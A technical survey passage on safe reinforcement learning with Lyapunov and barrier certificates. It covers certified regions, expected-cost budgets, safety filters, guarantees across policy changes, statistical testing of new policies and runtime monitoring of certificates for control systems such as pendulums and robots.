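The restricted agent never failed, but its final policy was 12% slower than the best one. The pendulum gains energy slowly near each turning point, where it moves slowly. The other agents could turn it around sooner by pushing against its motion, but the restricted agent could not, because this briefly lowers the energy and L must fall at every step. A simulated three-joint robot arm showed the same trade-off. The restricted agent's final cost was 13% higher, but its worst test run had a cost of 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent.

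With noise, an action is rarely certain to reduce L. Perkins and Barto's second theorem requires only that L never exceeds some U and that, at each step, it falls by Δ with probability at least r, whatever happened before. If L falls by Δ on n = U/Δ steps in a row, the system must reach T. This happens in each block of n steps with probability at least rⁿ, so the probability of missing T in m successive blocks is at most (1 − rⁿ)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. For n = 10 and r = ½, the bound allows an average of about 10,000 steps to reach T.

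The theorem guarantees arrival but does not limit failures along the way, and even the arrival guarantee may be weak. In one experiment, random disturbances were certain to bring the pendulum back near upright eventually under any controller. Yet in the first ten test runs, an agent with constant torques spent an average of 925 of 999 seconds away from upright, compared with 287 for an agent whose controllers were designed to return there. Perkins and Barto left to future work the supermartingale conditions that would also limit the probability of failure.

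The approach's main weakness is that the designer must know the dynamics to show that every action lowers L, the Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that with known dynamics the agent could learn in a simulator, where failures do no harm. Safety during learning matters most when the dynamics are uncertain.

### Learning the dynamics inside a certified region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) starts with a rough model and corrects it with measurements. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that, for each state x and action a, gives a prediction μ(x, a) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(x, a), which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The guarantee assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ(x, a) of the prediction simultaneously for all states,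 all actions and any amount of data.

Let V be a Lyapunov function with Lipschitz constant L_V. After one step, V can then be at most

V(μ(x, a)) + L_V βσ(x, a).

If the largest value V can take at the next state, given the error bounds, is below V(x), then V decreases under any dynamics those bounds allow. The program checks this condition on a grid, with the same safety margin τK that Žikelić and colleagues later used to cover the states between grid points. The certified region is the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c in which every grid point passes. A system that starts in this region stays there and settles at the resting point.

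For example, suppose V(x) = |x| and the model predicts that the system will move from 1 to 0.8, with an error of up to 0.3. V could rise to 1.1, so the check fails. If further measurements reduce the possible error to 0.1, V will be at most 0.9, and the state passes as long as the grid margin is below 0.1. The region therefore grows without any change to the policy.

The algorithm repeats five steps:

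1. Adjust the policy to reduce its predicted cost, with a penalty wherever V might not fall.
2. Compute the certified region for the new policy.
3. Find the states and actions in this region from which V cannot exceed c after one step.
4. Among these, pick the pair with the most uncertain outcome, use the current policy to drive the system there, and try the action.
5. Add the result to the model.

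An exploratory action is allowed to raise V, which Perkins and Barto's method forbids. If c = 1, the agent may take an action predicted to raise V from 0.5 to 0.8 with an error of up to 0.1, because V will be at most 0.9, so the system remains in the region and the policy can bring it back.

The first round needs a policy that is already safe in some small region, because otherwise the agent has no certified region in which to take measurements safely. The rough model can often supply this policy, since most models are accurate near the resting point. If a later update shrinks the region, the agent can return to the previous policy, whose guarantee is still valid.

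Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region is safe and no measurement takes the system out of it, however many updates follow. The risk does not grow with the number of updates because every update is safe as long as the error bounds are correct.

For Gaussian processes, the theorem uses

β = b + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s describes the measurement noise and γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal about the model's error. Tightening δ from 1% to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) only from 4.6 to 13.8, so a small δ is fairly cheap. The constant b limits how irregular the model's error can be. The user has to supply it, and the guarantee is invalid if b is too small.

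In the 2017 experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The rough model of the pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and the policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell, and the certified region lay within the truly safe region.

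However, the theorem does not cover this experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious for efficient learning. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of outcomes at any one state, but the theorem requires the bounds to hold at every state at once. The theorem also assumes that only the measurements are noisy, not the dynamics, so it does not apply to a drone in gusty wind.

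Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that this method and a similar one that Xia and colleagues proposed in 2025 still have the drawback of needing a safe starting policy.

### A budget for expected cost

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) limits expected cost instead of confining the agent to a region. Each state x has a cost d(x), for example 1 if the agent is on an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of an episode, which ends after a limited number of steps, must not exceed d₀.

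They look for a nonnegative function L that is zero at the end of the episode, at most d₀ at the starting state x₀, and satisfies

d(x) + E[L(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ L(x)

at every state before the end. L(x) is then an upper bound on the expected cost still to come. To see this, apply the inequality at x₀ and then repeatedly to the value of L that remains on the left. This gives

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[d(x₁)] + E[d(x₂)] + …,

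so every policy that satisfies the inequality at all states stays within the budget.

To find L, Chow and colleagues start from a policy that is already within the budget. Its own expected future cost, D(x), satisfies the inequality exactly, but leaves no room for an action that increases expected future cost. They therefore spread the unused part of the budget over the episode. In the simplest version, with N(x) as the expected number of steps left under the current policy,

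L(x) = D(x) + εN(x), where ε = (d₀ − D(x₀))/N(x₀).

This makes L(x₀) equal to d₀. Under the current policy, the left side of the inequality is L(x) − ε, since each step reduces N by one. A new policy therefore satisfies the inequality if, at each state, its expected next value of L exceeds the current policy's by at most ε. If the budget is 5, the current policy costs 3 and an episode lasts 100 steps on average, then ε is 0.02.

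This limit is linear in the action probabilities, so a linear program can find the best permitted change at each state. The new policy stays within the budget and becomes the starting point for the next update. If D and N are exact, every policy in the sequence is therefore within the budget.

### Expected cost and the probability of failure

If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, L is a stochastic barrier certificate, so the probability of any failure in an episode is at most d₀.

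This bound is useful only if d₀ is below 1. The 2018 experiments by Chow and colleagues used budgets of 5 and 1, which put no limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle. An agent stays within a budget of 5 if it hits five obstacles in every run, or if it hits 100 obstacles in 5% of runs and none in the rest.

Chow and colleagues remove this ambiguity by adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered the unsafe set, and assigning a cost only to the first entry. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure. Kushwaha and Biron caution that many algorithms limit only expected cost, which is weaker than forbidding failure at every step and different from limiting the probability of ever failing.

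A limit on the probability of failure applies to one episode at a time. If every policy used in training has a 1% chance of failing per episode, the agent will fail ten times on average in 1,000 episodes. This may be acceptable for a robot that can bump into a wall and continue, but not for one that a single failure would destroy.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 625 squares with obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. With known dynamics, one version of the algorithm stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. The common *Lagrangian method*, which adds a penalty for cost to the agent's objective, exceeded the budget when there were many obstacles. In later tests, neural networks learned the costs from experience, and the agent started from a random policy, which did not meet the theorem's requirement of a safe start. Once an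 agent found a policy within the budget, its later policies also stayed within it.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions such as motor speeds. It is impossible to enforce a separate limit at each of infinitely many states while adjusting the network's weights. One version therefore enforces only the average limit over sampled states. The other corrects each action as the agent takes it. Let a₀ be the proposed action, a_B the current policy's action, and g the gradient of the expected future value of L with respect to the action. The nearest action that meets a linear approximation of the limit is

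a = a₀ − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·(a₀ − a_B) − ε)/(g·g)).

If the proposed action already meets the limit, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the correction moves the action just far enough.

Because the networks and the linear formula are only approximate, Chow and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction". In simulated running and collecting tasks, their methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it stable, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit. But when a simulated robot had to find its way through a building with a limit on the total energy of its collisions, every method's total ended above the limit. Chow and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit.

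They nevertheless ran one of the learned policies on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people. This is encouraging evidence about the policy, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks every action before the agent takes it. It can use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. Suppose that the state moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a, where g(x) now describes how the action affects the state. If the learner proposes a₀, the filter solves

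minimise |a − a₀|², subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The constraint is the noise-free control barrier condition, with the rate of change of h on the left. Because the constraint is linear in a, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step. If the model is exact, there is no noise and the program always has a solution, the system stays safe from the first action, however bad the learner's proposals are.

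*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the program can have no solution. The dynamics are dx/dt = x + a, and the system is safe below x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 1, the constraint is a ≤ 1 − 2x, which a motor of unlimited strength can always satisfy.

Now suppose the motor can only supply actions between −0.5 and 0.5. Beyond x = 0.75, no available action satisfies the constraint. But failure is already unavoidable once x exceeds 0.5, because even the strongest push backwards cannot stop x from growing. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the filter still finds admissible actions, but none of them can prevent failure. The designer therefore has to certify a smaller region. With h = 0.5 − x, the constraint becomes a ≤ 0.5 − 2x, which the motor can satisfy at every state up to 0.5. Finding such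 an h for a complicated system is as hard as finding any other certificate.

If the program has no solution, the designer can loosen the constraint by an amount s and add a penalty ps² to the objective. The filter then always returns an action, but the safety guarantee does not hold when s is above zero. Kushwaha and Biron describe this technique for Lyapunov conditions that conflict with other constraints. Loosening a Lyapunov condition may delay the agent's arrival at its goal, but the agent must still satisfy any separate barrier constraint. Other filters switch to a backup policy computed in advance.

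A filter can also cause *deadlock*, in which admissible actions exist but the agent makes no progress. If an obstacle is directly between a robot and its goal, the filter may remove the forward part of every proposed action and leave the robot standing still. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock and the lack of admissible actions as the open problems for filters with strict barrier constraints.

Noise makes the choice of constraint harder. Safety with probability 1 can require a push that grows without limit near the edge of the safe region, as in the corrected theorem of So and colleagues. Wang, Meng and colleagues propose a milder condition, that h must not fall on average. If h is at most M in the safe region, then by Ville's inequality applied to M − h, the system stays safe with probability at least h(x₀)/M. If h starts at M/2, this bound is 50% over any horizon. If the filter instead lets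 h fall on average at a rate of up to 0.1h per second, the bound drops to 18% after ten seconds. But, like other supermartingale conditions, the milder condition cannot hold throughout a bounded region with persistent noise.

For systems with finitely many states, a *shield* does the same job as a filter. The designer writes the requirement in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing sequences of events. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while it is busy. A program then uses a model of the system to work out which actions to block. According to Kushwaha and Biron, agents in one study learned better with a shield than without one, but the shield needed prior information about the system.

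### States the policy has not visited

Kushwaha and Biron report that research has shifted since 2017 towards methods that do not need a model. Chang and colleagues proposed one such method in 2021, in which a neural network learns a Lyapunov function V from recorded steps. For a step from x to x′ that takes time Δt, the method estimates the rate of change of V as (V(x′) − V(x))/Δt. It then trains V to reduce the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions over the recorded states.

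Even an average violation of zero shows only that V falls at the states in the data, which are mostly states the current policy visits. Suppose a robot has always turned left at a junction. V may satisfy every condition in the left-hand corridor, but its values in the right-hand corridor are guesses. If an update makes the robot turn right, no data from that corridor supports the certificate that justified the update. Kushwaha and Biron describe the validity of certificates under such *distribution shift* as an open problem.

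The update can make this problem worse. If it favours actions that lead to low values of V, and the network underestimates V in an unfamiliar state, the update will steer the agent towards that state. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method guards against this because its error bounds are wide in unfamiliar states, so those states fail the check until the agent has taken measurements nearby. An ordinary neural network gives a single value for V with no error bound.

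Newer methods are still tested mostly in simulation. The six Lyapunov methods from 2025 in Kushwaha and Biron's comparison ran on simulated systems, including standard control benchmarks, a small power grid and a quadrotor drone. Kushwaha and Biron identify systems with many variables, and systems the agent can observe only in part, as the main obstacle to wider use. A certificate is a function of the full state, so an agent that senses only part of the state cannot evaluate it directly. Chow and colleagues' robot had this limitation, since it had no map of the building and sensed nearby obstacles only with a laser scanner.

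## Does a guarantee survive repeated changes of policy?

Suppose that every policy an agent will ever use has its own valid certificate. The agent can still fail when it moves from one policy to another. Take a system without noise whose state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and two policies that act on it as follows:

- policy 1 moves (x, y) to (2y, 0), which is multiplication by the matrix [[0, 2], [0, 0]];
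- policy 2 moves (x, y) to (0, 2x), which is multiplication by [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Used alone, either policy brings every state (x, y) to (0, 0) in two steps. Policy 1, for example, sets x to twice the old y and sets y to zero, so a second step makes x zero too. But from (1, 0), policy 2 leads to (0, 2), and policy 1 then leads to (4, 0). An agent that keeps alternating between them multiplies x by 4 every two steps, so x exceeds a million after 20 steps.

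Both policies have Lyapunov functions. V₁ = x² + 5y² falls by x² + y² at each step of policy 1, and V₂ = 5x² + y² falls by the same amount at each step of policy 2. However, one step of policy 1 from the state (0, 2) raises V₂ from 4 to 80.

How the agent chooses between the policies also matters. Suppose the system fails when |x| + |y| reaches 1,024, and the agent picks a policy by a fair coin toss at each step. The next value of |x| + |y| is then 2|y| or 2|x| with equal probability, so on average it stays the same. By Ville's inequality, the system fails from (1, 0) with probability at most 1/1,024. If the agent instead alternates between the policies from the same state, starting with policy 2, the system always fails at the tenth step. A learning agent chooses its policy based on what has happened so far, so a guarantee has to cover every rule of that kind.

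### One certificate for many policies

A *common certificate* is a single function B whose conditions hold under every policy in a set. If one exists, the bound B(x₀) holds no matter how often or why the agent changes policy within the set.

To prove this, let the agent choose its policy at step k using everything that has happened up to then. The noise at step k is still drawn independently of that history, so the average of B one step later is the same as if the agent had always used this policy. By the policy's expected-decrease condition, this average is at most B(xₖ). Therefore B is not expected to rise, given the whole past, which is all that Ville's inequality requires.

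The walker on the unbounded line, which fails at height 20, moves up with probability 0.4. A learner could instead vary this probability, p, from step to step without exceeding 0.4. Each step would then multiply the average of B(x) = 1.5^(x−20) by 1.5p + (1 − p)/1.5, which is at most 1 for every p up to 0.4. The learner can therefore change p a million times, and the walker will still fail with probability at most 0.03%.

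The proof fails if the agent can see the noise before it chooses a policy. Suppose a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 decides each move. One policy goes up when the number is below 0.4, and another goes up when it is above 0.6. Each goes up with probability 0.4, so B is valid for both, but an agent that sees the number first can go up with probability 0.8 by choosing whichever policy goes up for that number.

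A common certificate also has to allow for the worst sequence of choices. A walker that always used p = 0.3 would fail with probability about one in 23 million, but the common certificate still gives a bound of 0.03%. At each state, a common certificate must be at least as high as the highest failure probability that any rule for choosing policies can produce from there. For the two policies above, that probability is 100% at (1, 0), so they have no useful common certificate.

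### Boxes of safe weights

Training changes a neural policy's weights, so a convenient set of policies is a box in weight space, with one permitted interval for each weight. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) computed such boxes for Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian, any weights can occur, so these networks usually have a small chance of producing an unsafe action. The method keeps only draws in which every weight lies within a fixed distance of its mean.

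The certificate is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one. From any state in the set, no weights in the box of allowed weights can take the system outside it in one step. A learner-verifier loop searches for the set. Because the condition covers every choice of weights at every step, the agent can draw new weights from the box each time it acts and still stay in the set.

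Lechner and colleagues propose moving a policy's weights back into a verified box after every training update, which would keep the policy safe indefinitely as it learns. For an inverted pendulum, the largest verified box reached two standard deviations either side of the mean when the first layer had fixed weights, and 1.5 when all layers were random. For an unstable linear system, the figures were 2 and 0.5. The experiments did not test how much a policy could learn inside these boxes, and the environments were deterministic.

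In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained policies inside a box, which assigns an interval to each network weight. Their method applies to systems with finitely many states and needs a list of the actions that can lead to an unsafe state in one step. In any state with such an action, the network must give its highest score to a safe action. If n actions are safe and their combined probability is above n/(n + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(n + 1). Every unsafe action has a probability below 1/(n + 1), so the top-scoring action is safe. Interval arithmetic checks that the combined probability exceeds this threshold for all weights in the box at once. After each later update, the method clips every weight to its interval.

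In one test, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares, without falling into any holes. It then adapted to a lake with the holes in different places. The researchers repeated this ten times for each method and then sent the agents back to the first lake.

| Method of adaptation | Safe on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 100% |
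| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% |

On a larger lake of 64 squares, clipping slightly reduced success on the second task. The guarantee covers only the first lake, so it does not stop the agent from falling into the new holes while it learns where they are. It also assumes that the agent always takes its top-scoring action, so it does not cover random exploration.

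An agent that must meet several requirements has to stay where their boxes overlap, and each new requirement can only shrink that region. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) studied this for classifiers that must stay accurate on old tasks while they learn new ones. Their program kept enlarging the region, but the versions that left the most room to learn a second task appeared early, so the largest region is not always the most useful. Later growth seems to have been mainly in weights that hardly affect the output. The bounds from interval arithmetic also become looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change.

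### How far a policy may drift

A certificate made for one policy often covers similar policies too. Suppose that under policy π, B falls by at least ε per step on average at every relevant state. Let a new policy choose actions that differ from π's by at most η. Under the same noise, the next states then differ by at most L_f η, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The values of B at those states differ by at most L_B L_f η, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. Under the new policy, therefore,

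E[B(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ B(x) − ε + L_B L_f η.

After a policy change, B is still a valid certificate if L_B L_f η ≤ ε, where η is the largest change in the actions. With ε = 0.05, L_B = 10 and L_f = 1, the actions may change by up to 0.005.

This limit applies to the total distance from the certified policy, not to each update. If every update changes the actions by 0.0001 in the same direction, the fiftieth update reaches the limit. Updates in different directions may partly cancel, so measuring the actual distance can give the agent more room than adding up the sizes of the updates. If the agent goes beyond the limit, B may rise by up to L_B L_f η − ε per step on average. B is then only a c-martingale, and its bound grows with time.

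A designer can choose a looser certificate to allow for more policy change. For the walker, 1.5^(x−20) has no slack at p = 0.4, because any increase in p makes its average rise. The certificate 1.2^(x−20) gives a bound of 2.6% instead of 0.03%, but it remains valid for every p up to 5/11, or about 0.4545. More generally, r^(x−20) is valid for every p up to 1/(1 + r). Its bound is the exact failure probability at that largest p, so it overstates the risk only for walkers with a smaller p.

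Certificates can also be trained to tolerate larger errors. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) considered systems without random noise in which each coordinate of the next state may be off by up to δ, and the error can differ at every step. If L is the certificate's Lipschitz constant, the margin shrinks from ε to ε − Lδ, so they added a penalty for large L to the training loss. This raised the largest error that a verifier could certify from 0.0015 to 0.0084 for a pendulum, and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 for a docking task.

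They leave errors in the policy's output to future work, but the conversion is simple because the certificate tolerates any change in the actions of size η, provided L_f η ≤ δ. The Lipschitz formula can be much too conservative. With the pendulum's margin of 0.005, it permits errors of only about 0.0012, a seventh of what the verifier could certify by checking the perturbed states directly.

### Paying for each change

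Larger changes of policy need a new certificate. Let B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on be the certificates of successive policies. If the agent makes its jth change at state x, the value of the certificate in use jumps from Bⱼ₋₁(x) to Bⱼ(x). The *switching cost* is the size of this jump if it is upwards, and zero otherwise. The total risk then satisfies

P(the system ever fails) ≤ B₀(x₀) + E[cost₁] + E[cost₂] + …

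The proof is the same as for c-martingales, except that expected switching costs replace the per-step allowance. Between changes of policy, the expected value of the certificate in use does not rise, and at the jth change it rises by at most E[costⱼ].

Steinhardt and Tedrake's theorem covers policy changes on a fixed schedule, because their barrier may depend on time as well as state. The argument above also covers changes that the agent makes in response to events, because each expected cost is an average over everything that could have happened before the change.

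This bound can be far lower than the sum of the separate policies' risks, because a change of policy adds to it only when the new certificate has a higher value than the old one. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 policies, and each certificate has the value 1% when its policy takes over. Adding these values gives 1,000%, which is useless. But if the old certificate's value is also 1% at each change, the changes add nothing to the bound, and the total risk is at most 1%.

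Even small increases in the bound on failure probability accumulate if they do not shrink. If B₀(x₀) is 0.01 and every change of policy adds 0.001, the bound reaches 100% after 990 changes. If the kth change adds at most 0.01/k² instead, the increases total less than 0.0165, and the bound stays below 2.7% forever. A *risk budget* divides a total failure probability among successive changes in this way. The agent can stay within the budget by comparing the old and new certificates at its current state and postponing any change that would add too much.

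The limit on each change becomes very strict, since the thousandth change may raise the certificate's value by only 0.00000001. Whether an agent can meet this limit depends on the system. Suppose the walker is at height 0 and is to switch from p = 0.4 to p = 5/11, which replaces the certificate 1.5^(x−20) with 1.2^(x−20). Switching immediately raises the certificate's value by 0.026. If the walker first sinks to height −50, which takes 250 steps on average, switching raises the value by only 0.000003. At height −100 the increase is less than one billionth.

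When a drone hovers in a steady wind, the wind keeps the value of its certificate from falling towards zero. However long the drone waits, switching to a riskier policy therefore raises the bound on its probability of failure by at least some minimum amount. Poorly fitted certificates raise the bound further. Steinhardt and Tedrake warn that their simplest method of choosing a barrier works badly for systems that change over time, because its overestimates of risk compound.

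### Waiting between changes

Control engineers use a similar argument to prove that a system settles. In the method of *multiple Lyapunov functions*, each policy has its own function, and the engineer compares the functions' values whenever the policy changes. A *dwell time* is a minimum number of steps between policy changes.

Suppose each function shrinks at every step of its own policy to at most λ times its previous value, with λ below 1. Suppose also that no function is ever more than μ times another at the same state. If the agent keeps a policy for τ steps and then changes it, the current function ends at no more than μλ^τ times its earlier value. The system therefore settles, whatever the order of the policies, if μλ^τ is below 1. This holds when

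τ > ln μ / ln(1/λ).

For the two policies at the start of this section, one step of policy 1 takes V₁ from x² + 5y² to 4y², which is at most 0.8 times its previous value. By symmetry the same holds for V₂ and policy 2, so λ = 0.8. The two functions differ by a factor of at most 5. By the formula, the agent must therefore wait 8 steps between policy changes, although either policy brings the state to zero in two steps.

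The functions x² + 100y² and 100x² + y² remove this gap, with λ = 0.04 and μ = 100. For τ = 2, μλ^τ is 0.16, so waiting two steps is enough. For τ = 1, μλ^τ is 4, which matches the growth of the alternating system, because its distance from zero doubles at every step and the quadratic functions therefore grow fourfold.

A dwell time is less useful for safety. Persistent noise keeps the certificates from shrinking by a fixed factor near the resting point, and even a system that settles may fail before it does. The switching-cost bound covers such failures because it limits the probability of failure directly and does not require the certificates to shrink.

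### Certifying the learning rule

The approaches so far treat the learner as an outsider that may do anything within certain limits. If the designers know how it learns, they can count the policy's parameters θ as part of the state. The learning rule then belongs to the dynamics, just as the laws of motion do. The certificate is a function B(x, θ), and its condition is

E[B(xₖ₊₁, θₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x, θₖ = θ] ≤ B(x, θ).

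The system's state and the policy's parameters evolve together under a single fixed law, so the usual proof applies to the combined system even when the policy changes. The combined state must also include everything else that affects learning, such as stored data and the training algorithm's internal variables.

Suppose the walker starts with p = 5/11. After each step, it has a 10% chance of learning to use p = 0.4 from then on. A certificate that ignores the learning rule has to allow for a walker that never learns, so its bound from height 0 is 2.6%. A joint certificate can use the learning rule:

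- B = 1.77 × 1.5^(x−20) before the walker has learned;
- B = 1.5^(x−20) afterwards.

Before the walker learns, one step multiplies the average of 1.5^(x−20) by 1.0455. The factor in front falls on average from 1.77 to 0.9 × 1.77 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.693. The product of 1.0455 and 1.693 is just under 1.77, so the expected value of B does not rise. The walker's chance of ever failing is therefore at most 1.77 × 1.5^(−20), or 0.053%, nearly fifty times lower than the bound without the learning rule.

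In this example, the expected improvement in the policy offsets the danger of using the worse policy in the meantime, but only because it comes quickly enough. If the chance of learning were below about 4.3% per step, no factor in front of 1.5^(x−20) would be large enough to make up for the rise.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) also put parameters into the state, but they do so to handle systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown numbers u, such as the rate at which a network loses messages. Their *parameter flattening* turns each state s into a pair (s, u) and keeps u fixed at every step. They prove that this leaves every probability unchanged. Any method that finds certificates for ordinary systems can then look for a function V(s, u) that covers a range of parameters.

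In one of their examples, a walk's position s changes at each step by a + u plus a random amount between −0.75 and 0.25. The agent chooses a between 0 and 0.6, u is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the goal is to reach 90 from a start between 2 and 3. Their program found the policy "always choose 0.6" and a certificate that is linear in s and u. Under this policy, s increases by at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the value of u. Their method may also return a policy that takes u as an input, which an agent can follow only if it knows u.

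The walker also has a certificate of this kind, B(x, p) = ((1 − p)/p)^(x−20), which is valid for every fixed p below 0.5. It does not cover a walker whose p changes during the run. Changing p from 0.4 to 0.45 at height 0 raises B from 0.03% to 1.8%. To certify a learner, the designer has to replace the rule that u stays the same with the actual learning rule and check the condition again.

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) applies a barrier certificate directly to a learning rule. The system's state is the weights of an image classifier, and each training update is one step. An attacker may alter the training images by a limited amount. The unsafe set contains the weights at which these alterations have lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than a chosen threshold.

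The researchers could not write down the training dynamics in a form that a solver could handle. Instead, they trained a neural barrier on a sample of training runs and tested it on new ones. If N new runs show no violation, they can conclude with confidence 1 − β that the probability of a violation is at most ε, as long as

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, this takes 688 runs and gives a statistical guarantee about the trained classifier's accuracy. The guarantee does not cover an agent that acts in the world while it learns, which would need a certificate for the weights and the environment together.

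### Testing each new policy

The same formula applies to testing policies when nobody has a reliable model of the dynamics. A policy that fails in more than a fraction ε of episodes passes N independent test episodes with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. If N satisfies the inequality above, this probability is at most β.

An agent that keeps changing its policy needs a new test each time, and each test could wrongly pass a bad policy. To keep the chance of any such mistake to 1%, however many tests they run, the designers can allow the kth test an error probability of 0.0061/k², since these numbers add up to 0.01. The stricter limits add few trials to each test, because N depends only on the logarithm of β. The middle column of the table shows the number of trials needed if every policy may fail in up to 1% of episodes.

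| Policy change | Trials for a failure rate of at most 1% | Trials if all permitted failure rates add up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 508 | 837 |
| 10th | 966 | 160,000 |
| 100th | 1,425 | 23.5 million |
| 1,000th | 1,883 | 3.1 billion |

However, a constant failure rate of 1% still adds up over many policies. To limit the total risk over all future changes, the permitted failure rates must also shrink, for example to 0.0061/k² for the kth policy. If the agent runs each policy for one episode, the total risk is then at most 2%, with 1% from mistaken tests and 1% from failures of policies that rightly passed. The right-hand column shows that shrinking the rates this way soon becomes impractical, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε.

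The trials also have to take place in a simulator or another setting where failures do no harm, since otherwise the testing would cause the failures it is meant to prevent. An added risk per switch of one in a hundred million is easier to establish because the designers can calculate it from two certificates, but the calculation requires a correct model of the dynamics.

Selecting among candidates creates a further problem. Suppose a learner produces 100 candidate policies, all of which fail in slightly more than 1% of episodes. Each has about a 1% chance of passing a test with 459 trials, but the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the agent then adopts a policy that passed, the test's 99% confidence no longer holds for that policy.

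The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the error allowance by the number of tests. That number must include every candidate the learner could have adopted, not just the one it chose. With 100 candidates, each needs 917 trials instead of 459. *CORE-RL* (2026) corrects for nine tests per policy, one for each combination of disturbances to states and actions, and runs 10,000 episodes per test. It covers four policies in one navigation task. This correction is enough for statements about each policy separately, but a designer who used the results to choose one of the four would have to correct for all 36 tests.

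If the learner also trains on the test episodes, it can adapt to those particular episodes, so counting the candidates is not enough. Each test then needs fresh episodes that had no influence on the candidate.

Certifying a region of weights can remove the need for a separate statistical correction for each candidate policy. For each test example, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a bound on the worst result that any weights in the region could produce. The average of these bounds covers every policy in the region, so one correction is enough, provided that nobody used the test examples to choose the region. For scores between 0 and 1, an error allowance of 1% and 10,000 examples, the correction is 1.5 percentage points, however many policies in the region the learner tries.

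## Can a failing certificate be detected during operation?

The expected-decrease condition may no longer hold if the wind is stronger than the designers' model assumes or a motor has lost some of its force. A monitor that observes the system's states can detect this by computing the certificate's value at every step.

Without noise, a Lyapunov function must fall at every step, so a single observed rise refutes it. With noise, the condition applies to the average over all possible next states, but the monitor observes only one of them. The walker that moves up with probability 0.4 has a valid certificate that rises on two steps in five on average. Long runs of rises also prove little. The probability that ten given moves are all upward is about one in 10,000, but the walker produces such a run within about 16,000 steps on average, so a monitor that raises an alarm after ten rises in a row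 will eventually raise a false one.

### Betting against the certificate

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, turn many rises into evidence by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the certificate will do worse than its condition allows. After each step it computes a score,

s = (observed change − allowed change) / b.

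The allowed change is 0 for a barrier certificate and −ε for a certificate that must fall by ε on average. The number b is large enough that s can never be below −1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a *stake* λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has seen so far. Its wealth M then changes to

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ(1 + λₖsₖ₊₁).

While the certificate's condition holds, the expected score is at most zero, so no choice of stake can increase the expected wealth. The wealth also stays nonnegative, because no bet can lose more than the current wealth. The wealth is therefore a *test supermartingale*, meaning a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A monitor that raises an alarm at this threshold therefore has at most a probability δ of a false alarm, however long it runs. For δ = 1%, the threshold is 100.

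This bound holds for every rule for choosing stakes, so a poor rule delays the alarm but cannot raise the probability of a false alarm above δ. Engineers may also check the wealth after every step and then decide whether to continue. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes how researchers who keep collecting data until a result is significant produce findings that others cannot reproduce.

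Giacobbe and colleagues also cover certificates that are valid at first and fail later. The probability that the monitor raises an alarm before the first violation is at most δ.

### A robot on a hill

In the paper's running example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01. Each step succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the robot slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. With b = 0.02, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the expected score is 0.25 × 3/4 − 0.75 × 1/4 = 0, as it should be for a valid certificate.

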